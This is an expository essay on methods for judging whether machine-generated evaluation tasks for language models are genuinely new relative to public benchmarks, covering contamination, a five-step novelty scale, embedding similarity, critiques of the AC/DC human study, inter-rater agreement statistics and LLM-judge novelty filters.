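# Measuring whether generated evaluation tasks are new relative to public benchmarks

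## What it means for a test item to be new

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions or problems, called items, that researchers use to compare models. Each item has an answer or a scoring rule. Writing items by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers now often have a language model or a program write them, usually by altering or combining existing items (seeds). *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) formally describes this as applying a transformation to a static dataset, which is empty if the generator starts from nothing. The makers of generated items often say that the items are new.

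Researchers usually want new items because of contamination. A model trained on a benchmark's items, or close copies of them, can score well by recall. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 8% on GSM1k, a new set that other researchers wrote to match the difficulty of GSM8K. Some researchers also hope to find abilities or weaknesses that existing benchmarks do not test, and some need new items to support a claim about generalisation. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolve a population of small models on generated tasks, test them on public benchmarks, and conclude that the skills carry over to unfamiliar material. That conclusion would not follow if the generated tasks were near copies of the benchmark items.

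Four public benchmarks recur in this work. MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020) has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary school level to professional exams. GSM8K (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) has about 8,500 human-written school word problems that take two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic. HumanEval (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) has 164 hand-written Python exercises, each with several tests to check the solution. MBPP, or Mostly Basic Programming Problems (Austin, Odena and colleagues, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, 2021), has 974 short Python tasks that crowdworkers wrote at a beginning programmer's level, each with three tests.

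### What "out-of-distribution" means

Many of these papers use the technical term out-of-distribution, or OOD, for "new". The term has an exact meaning in the setting it comes from, where a model learns from pairs of inputs and labels, such as photographs and animal names. The training pairs follow a probability distribution P_train(X, Y), and the test pairs follow P_test(X, Y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines test data as OOD when the two distributions differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a model that learned from dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes, as when a classifier that knows only cats and dogs is shown a fox. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*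 (2021) makes a similar division for text. Film reviews and book reviews differ in their background vocabulary but use much the same words of praise.

This definition is hard to apply to benchmarks because a benchmark like GSM8K is a finite list that people wrote, not a sample from a known distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) needs a distribution to compute standard errors, so it assumes that the questions came from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". Garg and colleagues likewise assume a "true distribution" behind a dataset. The assumption does little harm to an error bar, but a claim of newness depends entirely on which population is assumed. A question about compound interest on a mortgage is probably outside the population if that means whatever the same GSM8K writers would have produced in another month of work, but inside it if the population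 is school mathematics. Either population could have yielded the same 8,500 items. A gap in the list doesn't settle whether an item is new either, since a quite probable kind of problem can still be missing from a sample, especially when items vary in many ways at once. The definition also compares two distributions, whereas a person judging newness usually has only one item, which can at best be improbable under the distribution that person has assumed.

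*OODBench* (2026), which deals with models that take both images and text, argues that when models train on much of the web, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data becomes ill-defined, so the old method of testing on a category missing from the training set no longer works. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studies a case small enough to control, in which a model trained only on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes, has to read stories with typos. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining OOD data by difference in distribution. They worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases, and they ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied.

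For generated test items, stating the scope means naming a reference set (the existing items used to judge newness), a feature to compare, and a baseline for how much ordinary items differ from one another. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) comes close to supplying all three. Its reference set is the 2,000 mathematics problems nearest the centre of a cluster, and its feature is closeness in meaning as a model computes it. It sorts test problems into bands from near to far, and the nearest band is something like a baseline.

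### New to what?

A test item can be new relative to any of three reference sets, which writers often conflate. The first is the named benchmarks, such as the four above. The second, which is far larger, is all published tasks, including those in textbooks, exam sites, puzzle books and code repositories. The third is the training data of a particular model. Dai and colleagues gave their human reviewers guidelines with this key question: "Would this task likely appear in existing AI benchmarks or training data?" Reviewers can check the benchmarks by reading them, but hardly anyone can check the training data, because most developers keep it private. The guidelines also count standard textbook problems as in-distribution, so a reviewer who labels a task "OOD" is claiming that it is new relative to all three sets.

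An item that is new to public benchmarks may still be publicly available elsewhere. When MMLU appeared, no earlier benchmark had included its professional psychology questions, but they drew on freely available practice questions for a licensing exam. The HumanEval problems were written by hand because the models under test had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing programming problems.

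Newness to training data also varies from model to model. In 2021 Austin and colleagues reported little overlap between the MBPP solutions and their own models' training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found material equivalent to every MBPP problem but nothing resembling MuSR, a public benchmark of reasoning about stories. The MBPP results differ partly because the data differ and probably also because the two teams counted different things as a match. The MuSR items had already been published but, as far as that search went, were new to Olmo 3. Newness also depends on when a model is trained. An item published today is new to every model that finished training yesterday, but perhaps not to any model that starts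 training next year.

### A scale of five steps

Whether a task is of a new type depends mostly on how it is solved. We use "task type" to mean a group of items that the same method solves, whatever their wording, names or numbers. Here is an invented item in the style of GSM8K: A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each. How much money does she take in? The answer is 12 × 3 = $36. A generator can produce items that differ from this seed to varying degrees.

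| Step | Change | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reworded | At $3 a loaf, what does a baker earn by selling 12 loaves? | $36 |
| 2 | Names and numbers changed | A florist sells 15 roses at $4 each. How much money does he take? | $60 |
| 3 | A condition added that changes the solution | A baker sells 12 loaves, the first 8 at $3 each and the rest at $2 each. How much money does she take? | $32 |
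| 4 | Joined to another known type | A baker sells 12 loaves a day at $3 each and saves all the money for a $180 oven. After how many days can she buy it? | 5 |
| 5 | A type absent from the reference set | One of a baker's 12 loaves is lighter than the others. What is the smallest number of weighings on a two-pan balance that is sure to find it? | 3 |

The last row assumes that GSM8K has no weighing puzzles. The same item would be at step 2 if it were compared with puzzle books, because the puzzle is a familiar one, usually with coins.

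The scale ranks an edit by how it changes the solution method, not by how much text it changes. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a set of altered competition problems, includes cases where the only edit is a larger key number. If the number is large enough, brute force stops working and the solver needs a general formula, so an edit that looks like step 2 belongs at step 3. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. To count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, one goes through the cases. For words of length n made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each, it is much quicker to count every possible string and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, which gives 3^n − 3.

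Deciding how narrowly to define "method" is harder. Sun and colleagues build their benchmark from 40 templates that each encode one strategy, so the templates define the methods. GSM8K has no such templates, and the baker's solution can be described as "multiply the quantity by the price" or, more broadly, as "do a few steps of arithmetic". Under the broader description, steps 3 and 4 don't change the method, and almost all of GSM8K is a single type.

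### Where a new type begins

People disagree about which step produces a new type of problem. The case for step 3, the added condition, is that a type is defined by its solution method, so changing the method changes the type. *MATH-Perturb* separates its simple and hard variants at this step. Its annotators checked that the simple variants can be solved with the same reasoning as the originals. The hard variants often change an essential condition, so that a convenient property such as symmetry no longer holds. A model that has learned only the original solution pattern will then get the problem wrong.

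*Question Begets Question* (2026), on generating problems for training, notes that simply asking for a similar problem tends to produce either a superficial rewrite or something unrelated. It therefore prescribes structural changes, such as asking for a different quantity or inverting the problem. It also rejects any variant with the same answer as the seed, though this check alone would exclude the reworded baker problem and accept the florist problem.

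The way people made the benchmarks is a reason against treating step 3 as enough to make an item new. Cobbe and colleagues tried to avoid problems that share a template or "differ only in superficial details". If they succeeded, two ordinary GSM8K items already differ about as much as the baker item and its step 3 variant. A generated item that differs this much is a good additional GSM8K problem, but most people would expect more from an item said to go beyond GSM8K.

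An experiment by Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) gives some support for drawing the line at step 4. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, they chained GSM8K test questions into 1,200 pairs, using the answer to the first question as an unknown X in the second. A model that correctly answers a share S1 of the first questions and S2 of the second questions on their own would be expected to solve S1 × S2 of the pairs, or 81% if it scores 90% on each. Most of the models they tested solved fewer. One specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored above 80% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, but solved fewer than 60% of the pairs. Leakage of the test questions does not seem to explain the shortfall, since most models did about equally well on the original questions and on copies with a changed number. The pairs therefore measured something that the separate questions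 did not. But the shortfall was found in models from 2024, so it is weak grounds for calling the pairs a new type of item.

Sun and colleagues set the stricter condition that the solver of a joined item must fuse the skills, not just apply them in sequence. The oven problem fails this condition. In their own example, which meets it, a model that has practised finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Some generated items are hard to classify this way, including one from Garg and colleagues that combines two seed problems. In one seed, the solver rotates a list, and in the other, the solver finds the largest sum that can be formed without using three consecutive elements. In the new problem, the solver must produce a rotated list in which no three consecutive elements add up to more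 than a threshold. This problem keeps little of the second seed except its wording, even though it looks like a fusion, because the solver no longer has to search for a largest sum and can rotate the list and then check each run of three.

A claim that a generator has uncovered an ability no benchmark tests requires step 5, because at step 4 every ingredient already has items of its own in the reference set. Supporting that claim means showing that no published task tests the ability. A patient reader could go through GSM8K and confirm that it has no weighing puzzles, but nobody can check all published tasks that way. Step 5 is also easy to reach when the reference set is narrow. Almost any chemistry question is a new type relative to GSM8K, but very few are relative to MMLU.

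The share of test items counted as new can double depending on how newness is defined. *AlgoBench* (2026) compares each generated programming problem with its seed, using a hand-made classification of algorithms. It finds that 27.3% need the same class of algorithm, 36.4% a different variant within the same broad family, and 36.4% a distinct class. Nearly 73% of the problems are therefore new in type if any change of method counts, but only 36% are if the class of algorithm must differ. Both figures compare a problem only with its own seed, so a problem counted as new may still closely resemble another item in the reference set.

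### Embeddings, cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

Finding that other item by hand is impractical when the reference set contains thousands of items, so researchers use a model for the first search. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the work of Garg and colleagues, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, researchers multiply the two lists number by number, add the products, and divide the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

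cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Suppose, with invented two-number embeddings, that the baker item is (4, 3), the florist item is (3, 4), and a question about how far a train travels in 3 hours at 60 km an hour is (0, 5). All three have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 between the baker and florist items and 15 / 25 = 0.60 between the baker and train items. If a generator then produces the weighing puzzle, with embedding (5, 0), its similarity is 0.80 to the baker item, 0.60 to the florist item and 0 to the train item. Its nearest neighbour in this reference set is the baker item, followed by the florist item.

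Two items can be close because they share a topic, even if they require different methods. In the example, the weighing puzzle is closer to the baker item than the train question is, because the puzzle and the baker item are both about loaves. But the train question and the baker item share a method, multiplying a rate by a quantity. Real embeddings mix topic, wording and method in proportions that nobody sets. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore use high cosine similarity to flag items for a further check, which determines whether they are new.

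Whether 0.80 is high or low depends on the baseline. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports one for written solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model reworded 300 solutions while keeping every step of the reasoning, and the reworded versions had an average similarity of 0.834 to their originals. Different solutions to the same question averaged 0.681. The averages for a paraphrase and a different line of reasoning are only about 0.15 apart, so a similarity of 0.68 does not mean "about a third new". Test questions or another embedding model would give other numbers, so each study has to measure its own baseline on ordinary items. Human judgements need a baseline too. The reviewers for Dai and colleagues, who did not know which tasks were generated, rated about 69% of the generated tasks and 10.2% of the ordinary benchmark tasks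 OOD.

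## Ratings by human experts

People who know the existing benchmarks can judge whether generated items are new. Dai and colleagues at Sakana AI asked such experts to judge the tasks on which their system, AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities), evolved its models. The experts rated about 69% of the tasks as out-of-distribution (OOD), but how much this shows about novelty depends on how the generator works and on what exactly the experts had to judge.

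### How AC/DC generates tasks

AC/DC evolves small language models alongside the tasks that test them. A larger "scientist" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the main runs, writes the tasks, starting from four hand-picked seeds: a short programming exercise, a question about the length of a circular queue, a multiple-choice law question, and a word problem about Natalia selling clips to her friends. The clips problem is also in GSM8K's training set, so at least one lineage of tasks starts from a problem in the reference set. Each task is a short Python program with two versions of a question and a scoring rule, which either runs code or uses a model to judge the answer.

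To make a new task, AC/DC picks a parent task and three other tasks at random from a pool of at most 250. It instructs the scientist model to write a related but harder task if most of the current small models solve the parent, and an easier one if few do. Otherwise, it asks for a different task, which may or may not take the parent as inspiration. In one run, Dai and colleagues allowed only the "harder" and "novel" instructions, and "harder" was more common until late in the run, when the small models reached their limits. A harder task related to an old one will often be at step 3 of the five-step scale, where an added condition changes the solution.

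Each proposal then goes through a novelty filter. An embedding model encodes a summary of the task (its name, description, supposed difficulty, the ability it measures and a sample question), and AC/DC retrieves the three most similar tasks in its archive by cosine similarity. The scientist model compares the proposal with these three and classifies whether it is "interestingly new". If it is, the scientist model tries to solve the task and has up to three rounds to repair the question or the scoring code. AC/DC then drops any task that none of the small models can solve and restores its parent task. Runs with different model families produced between 1,005 and 1,117 tasks.

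The filter compares a proposal only with other AC/DC tasks, so a close copy of an MMLU question would pass if the archive held nothing similar. The filter's prompt also lists difficulty and whether the tested model succeeded as considerations, neither of which has much to do with how a task is solved. So the filter helps to reduce repetition within the archive, but passing it is not evidence that a task is new relative to public benchmarks.

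The generated tasks the paper prints in full vary a good deal. One asks for the area of a segment of a circle with radius 5 and a central angle of 60 degrees. The solver subtracts the area of a triangle from that of a sector, about 13.09 − 10.83, and gets 2.26. This is almost certainly step 2, a known problem with other numbers, relative to a benchmark of competition mathematics such as MATH, though it would be step 5 relative to GSM8K alone. In another task, agent A puts a red ball in a box and tells agent B about it, agent C opens the box and sees the ball, and the solver must state what each agent knows. This would be step 5 relative to the four benchmarks introduced earlier, since none of them is likely to contain such a problem. Relative to all published tasks it is probably step 2, because puzzles about who knows what are old. The second version of the task only changes the red ball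 to a blue one.

### The human study

Three expert reviewers rated 45 generated tasks and 49 tasks from eight public benchmarks. (The paper's main text gives 47 generated tasks, but the published percentages and standard errors fit 45, the number in the appendix.) The benchmarks were MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BBH (tasks on which earlier language models did poorly). Reviewers did not know where a task came from. They saw each task next to the three most similar benchmark tasks, found by embedding search, and judged whether the task was correct, out-of-distribution (OOD) and creative.

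The guidelines list six signs that a task is out-of-distribution (OOD): it is unlikely to appear in standard benchmarks, it needs knowledge or skills that tests seldom cover, it combines domains in an unusual way, it requires new patterns of reasoning, similar examples would be hard to find in training data, and it tests abilities in unexpected ways.

| Label | Generated tasks (45) | 95% interval | Benchmark tasks (49) | 95% interval |
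|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 31 (68.9%) | 54% to 80% | 5 (10.2%) | 4% to 22% |
| Creative | 17 (37.8%) | 25% to 52% | 3 (6.1%) | 2% to 17% |

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which suit proportions from small samples. For a share p of n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 31 of 45 tasks this comes to (0.689 + 0.043 ± 0.142) / 1.085, or 54% to 80%. The true OOD rate for the archive could therefore be little more than half. But by the same method, the gap of 59 percentage points between the archive and the benchmark tasks has a lower limit of about 40, which is too large to be due to chance in which tasks the reviewers received. The intervals allow only for the choice of tasks, and three other reviewers might have given quite different rates.

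Much of this design is sensible. Reviewers who don't know the source can't favour the generated tasks on purpose. They are unlikely to remember eight benchmarks in detail, so the three neighbours give them something definite to compare with. The benchmark tasks provide a baseline for the 68.9%. Dai and colleagues say they expected some generated tasks to look familiar, since basic mathematics and coding tasks tend to resemble one another.

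The reviewers found 44 of the 45 generated tasks correct, but their guidelines limited the review to each task's definition and excluded its implementation. This matters because one of the printed examples has a faulty scoring rule. It asks for a function that finds the longest common subsequence of two lists, meaning the longest series of elements that occurs in both in the same order. For A, B, C, D, E and the same letters reversed, the scoring code expects all five letters, but the correct answer is a single letter. No correct program can pass that version, so models would fail it every time, and their failure could easily be mistaken for a weakness that older benchmarks had missed.

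### What the OOD label measures

The ratings don't establish Dai and colleagues' conclusion that AC/DC generates "novel task types beyond existing evaluation datasets". Several of the six signs concern how rare the topic is, only one concerns reasoning, and the guidelines don't say how many must be present. A word problem about the duty on a medieval salt shipment might qualify as novel because of its subject alone, even though the solver only has to multiply a value by a rate.

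The creativity ratings suggest that something like this happened. Reviewers rated 31 generated tasks as OOD but only 17 as creative, so at least 14 were OOD but not creative. Under the guidelines, a task is not creative if it is routine, mechanical, a simple variation of a very common problem or otherwise unoriginal. Some of these tasks may well apply routine methods in an unusual setting, which would make them new in topic but not in type.

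The benchmark tasks have a similar problem. Under the guidelines, reviewers judge whether a task would be likely to appear in existing benchmarks or training data. All 49 tasks came from benchmarks, so the five OOD labels among them were mistakes on that question. All five were on MMLU-Pro, where reviewers labeled a third of the tasks OOD, and GPQA, where they labeled a sixth OOD (the percentages fit 4 of 12 and 1 of 6). Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the protocol works, since graduate-level questions can seem new because they are complex. But a generated task on a specialist subject can seem new for the same reason, and the overall baseline of 10.2% understates how often that happens.

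The three neighbours may have lowered the baseline further. If the search covered a task's own benchmark, a GSM8K problem appeared next to three other GSM8K problems, and hardly anyone would then call it OOD. Nothing in the appendix on the study indicates that a task's own benchmark was excluded. A generated task could not appear next to others from its own set, because the search covered only benchmark tasks. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The OOD rate was zero for six benchmarks and above zero for two that cover a range of advanced subjects, where the nearest neighbours are probably less alike. A fairer comparison would exclude the whole benchmark from the search, so that each GSM8K problem appeared with its neighbours from the other seven. The OOD rate would then measure how new an ordinary human-written benchmark looks compared with the rest, and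 generated tasks would have to exceed that rate. Three neighbours are also few, since a duplicate worded very differently may not be among the closest matches.

The study also lacked a paraphrase control, a set of reworded benchmark items shown to the same reviewers. This seems especially important here because AC/DC tasks share a style. Many end with instructions on answer format, such as rounding to two decimal places or leaving out explanations. Reviewers could have learned to recognise the style without being told the source, and a task in an unfamiliar format may look unlike any benchmark even when the problem is old. If the scientist model had rewritten some GSM8K and MBPP items in the same format, their OOD rate would have shown how much the style affects the ratings.

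Dai and colleagues then tested models on the 31 tasks labelled OOD. Three models that AC/DC had made by merging others solved 77% of them on average, against 54% for the three models it started from, a relative gain of 44%. On the full archive of 1,094 tasks from that run, the relative gain was 19%. They took this as a sign that merging helps most on unfamiliar tasks. But the starting models did about as well on the OOD tasks as on the full archive, where they solved 53%, so the OOD tasks were not unusually hard for ordinary models. The three merged models were also the ones that scored best on the full archive, which includes the 31 OOD tasks.

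### Whether raters agree

The paper describes agreement between the reviewers as strong, based on chi-square tests with p = 0.57 for OOD and p = 0.46 for correctness. These tests compare how often each reviewer used a label. A high p-value means the data show no clear difference in those rates, which is also likely when there are few data. The tests don't measure whether two reviewers would give the same task the same label.

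The study could not have measured agreement between reviewers, because it collected 94 assessments of 94 tasks, so each task had only one reviewer. The published figures fit a division of the generated tasks into groups of 14, 13 and 18. If reviewers called 64%, 62% and 78% of the tasks in those groups OOD, the test would produce the reported p = 0.57. The test can therefore miss a difference of 16 percentage points between reviewers' rates, and the reviewers could still disagree on many individual tasks.

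Even the rates at which reviewers called tasks creative differed (p = 0.02). One reviewer called 21.4% of the generated tasks creative and another 69.2%. The highest rate for any reviewer on the benchmark tasks was 17.6% (3 of 17), so a single reviewer must have given all three creative labels those tasks received. On their project page, Dai and colleagues nevertheless summarize the study as showing that people found the AC/DC tasks more interesting and creative than benchmark tasks, and they leave out the OOD result.

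Measuring agreement requires at least two raters on the same items. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and P_e is the share expected if each had handed out the same labels at random. Suppose that two raters judge the same 20 items and each calls 12 of them OOD. By chance they would both say OOD on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of items and both say "not OOD" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so P_e = 0.52. If they actually agree on 14 items, P_o is 0.70 and kappa is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. The same two rates are compatible with very different amounts of agreement:

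| Both say OOD | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 70% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 20% | −0.67 |

A test that compared only how often each rater says OOD would give the same result for all three rows, because each rater says it 12 times in each row.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. Suppose three raters judge four items, and the numbers who label each item OOD are 3, 2, 1 and 0. All three pairs of raters agree on the first and last items, and only one of the three pairs agrees on each of the other two, so the average agreement is 2/3. Half of the labels are OOD, so chance agreement is 1/2, and kappa is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/3.

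Kappa can be low simply because nearly all the items deserve the same label. If two raters each call 5 of 50 benchmark items OOD, with 2 in common, they agree on 88% of the items, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.33. For kappa to be informative, a study needs a fair number of both clearly old and clearly new items.

Studies that measured how well raters agree on novelty, or something close to it, have mostly found moderate agreement. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), five people ranked 30 pairs of problems and solutions by novelty. The correlations between one annotator's ranking and those of the other four ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical order. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts judged which of two research questions was less obvious and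 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if ties were impossible. Agreement was somewhat higher on narrower questions. Two annotators for *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty in text, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on whether generated questions were valid. Four raters for *NovBench* (2026), who chose the better of two written assessments of a paper's novelty rather than rating the novelty themselves, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72.

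In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to invent ways to pass the time in a room full of household objects. They gave the model GPT-4o the same assignment, along with each person's values and style of thinking. Another 75 people, who did not know which tasks came from the model, each rated 50 of the resulting tasks from 0 to 10 on novelty, fun, difficulty and other qualities. Each task received about five ratings.

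For ratings on a numerical scale, the intraclass correlation takes the place of kappa. It estimates what share of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences between the tasks, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. Lu and colleagues report values from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on the quality rated, with no separate figure for novelty. These values describe the average of about five raters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

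R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Solving for r with R = 0.58 and k = 5 gives r = 0.58 / (5 − 4 × 0.58), or about 0.22. A single rating of the least reliable quality is therefore mostly noise, and raising the reliability of the average rating to 0.8 would take about 15 raters. The tasks were everyday activities such as pillow fights, so these numbers don't apply directly to test items, but they are a reason for caution about any study with one rating per item.

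Raters in the same study found the GPT-4o tasks more novel than the human ones. Yet 74% of the GPT-4o tasks fell under a single theme, mental and artistic activities, and 11% were about music, compared with 1% of the human tasks. Someone who rates tasks one at a time can find each of them novel without noticing that many share the same idea. Likewise, the ratings don't show whether the 31 AC/DC tasks labelled OOD belong to thirty new types or to three.

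### Designing a stronger study

Reviewers can show that a task is old by finding one published match, but failing to think of a match is only weak evidence that the task is new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore gave 13 experts 50 research proposals and papers in total, all written by language models, and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works, which is similar to step 4 of the scale for test items.

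Eighteen of the 50 documents (36%) received a 4 or a 5, and only two received a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of the documents). Two of the confirmed cases were among four documents taken from an earlier study, in which experts had rated a language model's proposals as more novel than human ones. The experts checking for plagiarism were told to presume it, which might have led them to overreport it, and there were no human-written documents for comparison. But anyone can check a claim that names its source, which isn't possible with a bare "OOD". Reviewers of test items could also search for the closest published item and write it down before they give a rating.

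It would also help if reviewers rated separately whether the topic, the answer format and the method of solution are absent from the named benchmarks. Only the rating for method bears on whether a task is of a new type. The ratings could leave out training data, since reviewers can't inspect it.

The most useful addition would probably be decoys, items whose place on the five-step scale is known in advance. A researcher would alter benchmark items to make decoys for steps 1 to 4 and add some items of a type that the reference set lacks. All of them should have the same format as the generated items. Gupta and Pruthi made something like step 1 decoys when they had GPT-4o paraphrase 480 published papers to test plagiarism detectors. The OOD rate at each step would show how different an item has to be before reviewers call it OOD. Step 4 decoys only combine two known types, so if reviewers call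 65% of them OOD, a rate of 69% for the generated tasks is no evidence that those tasks go beyond step 4.

Decoys also make it possible to correct the headline figure. Suppose that reviewers call a share f of the old decoys OOD and a share d of the new ones, and that every generated task is as easy to classify as the decoys of its kind. The share of generated tasks that are really new is then

(observed share − f) / (d − f)

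The 69% from AC/DC can be corrected for reviewer error, assuming that reviewers recognise 90% of new items. If they also mislabel 10% of old items, as they did with the benchmark tasks, the corrected share is 59 / 80, or 74%. If they mislabel 40% of reworded items in the AC/DC format, the share is 29 / 50, or 58%, and if they mislabel 60%, it is 9 / 30, or 30%. Nobody knows which is closest for AC/DC, because no one has measured f on reworded items.

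Such a study is affordable, but it would need about 540 ratings, compared with 94 for AC/DC. This assumes three raters per item, 20 decoys for each of the five steps, and about 80 generated items, which would reduce the uncertainty to 10 percentage points either way. Researchers should also publish the individual ratings so that others can recompute the agreement. The overview of Sakana AI's *AC/DC* code repository lists the task generator, the seed tasks and the evaluation scripts but mentions no data from the human study. Lu and colleagues collected some 3,750 ratings, but their raters needed no special expertise, whereas few people know eight benchmarks well. Language models are a cheaper source of ratings, but in *AutoCode* (2025), which generated competitive programming problems, novelty ratings from OpenAI's o3 model correlated at only 0.11 with those of human experts.

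## Ratings by language models

A system that generates tasks can produce thousands of proposals in one run, far more than experts could read, so its developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to decide which ones are new. How useful the judge's decisions are depends mostly on the question it is given and which existing items it is shown.

### The "interestingly new" filter

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes ACD, an earlier system that works much like AC/DC. A "scientist" model writes tasks that probe a single "subject" model. In the main experiment, GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds. In each round, the scientist received some earlier tasks and wrote a new one, which it could revise up to five times based on the subject's results.

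ACD then filters the proposal as AC/DC does. It embeds a description of the task, retrieves the five closest tasks from its archive (AC/DC retrieves three) and asks a model whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them. GPT-4o judges every proposal, whichever model wrote it, and its prompt includes the novelty of the subject area among the suggested criteria.

In the main experiment, 1,330 of the 5,000 proposals (about 27%) passed, and the whole run cost about $450. Around one proposal in five was still passing at the end, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that ACD had not yet found everything GPT-4o can do.

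The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and ACD adds all the others. As with AC/DC, a pass therefore shows only that a task is new within the run, not relative to MMLU or GSM8K.

Some of the tasks that passed are very old. One asks the solver to place the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3 × 3 grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds to 15, the best-known magic square. Another, from a run with the smaller model Llama3-8B as the subject, is the classic puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a digit. A third is a logic puzzle about five houses. Lu and colleagues mention a 17-clue variant that they could not find online, but the version in their appendix has 15 clues and is nearly identical to the "zebra puzzle" that *Life International* magazine printed in 1962. They searched the web for each example they presented, to make sure that the subject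 had not memorised it, so a quick search evidently misses some famous items.

The pass rate also depends heavily on which model writes the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the judge, 2,873 of 5,000 proposals passed, more than twice as many. Lu and colleagues found these tasks more creative and interdisciplinary. But when they clustered the tasks by topic, nine of the 46 clusters, containing 633 tasks (22% of the total), had "quantum" in their names. Their topics include quantum-inspired linguistics, music, storytelling and climate modelling. A judge that considers subject area can easily rate each of these as new, although the solver may be doing much the same thing each time, writing a plausible design for an imaginary system.

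Nobody compared the filter's decisions with human judgments. Lu and colleagues surveyed people about the GPT-4o tasks, but asked whether each task was valid, how hard it was and whether the subject had solved it. They also tried to identify surprising tasks. People called about 37% of the tasks surprising, which was too many to be useful, and a model's predictions of what people would find surprising didn't consistently match the researchers' view, so the researchers picked the surprising examples by hand.

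### Whether two problems are the same exercise

A model's judgments are less subjective when the question is narrower. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a model decide only whether two mathematics problems are repetitions of the same exercise, and they use the answer in training. Their method, R-Quest, starts from two copies of a small model and trains them in turn, one to write problems and the other to solve them.

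An earlier method of this kind, R-Zero, tried to discourage repetition by grouping problems with similar wording and penalising large groups. It measured similarity with BLEU, a score of how many short word sequences two texts share. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, sort 200 problems from R-Zero's fifth round by type of exercise. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample. The BLEU-based grouping had split the most common type across 22 groups, so the penalty for writing another problem of that type was small.

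In R-Quest, the judge must answer "same type" when two problems have essentially the same distinctive mathematical set-up and require the same kind of task. Two problems can be the same type even if their constants, coefficients, variables, formulas or bounds differ, but a shared broad topic or similar wording is not enough. If the judge finds no clear and specific common pattern, it must answer "different".

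By these criteria, the baker with 12 loaves at $3 and the florist with 15 roses at $4 are the same exercise. The baker problem and the train-distance problem would probably count as different, because they share only the step of multiplying a rate by a quantity, which is hardly a distinctive set-up. Two problems can therefore be different exercises but the same task type, since one method solves both. The criteria also treat unclear cases as new. That makes sense in training, where too many false matches would penalise variety, but anyone testing a claim of newness would want unclear cases to count as matches.

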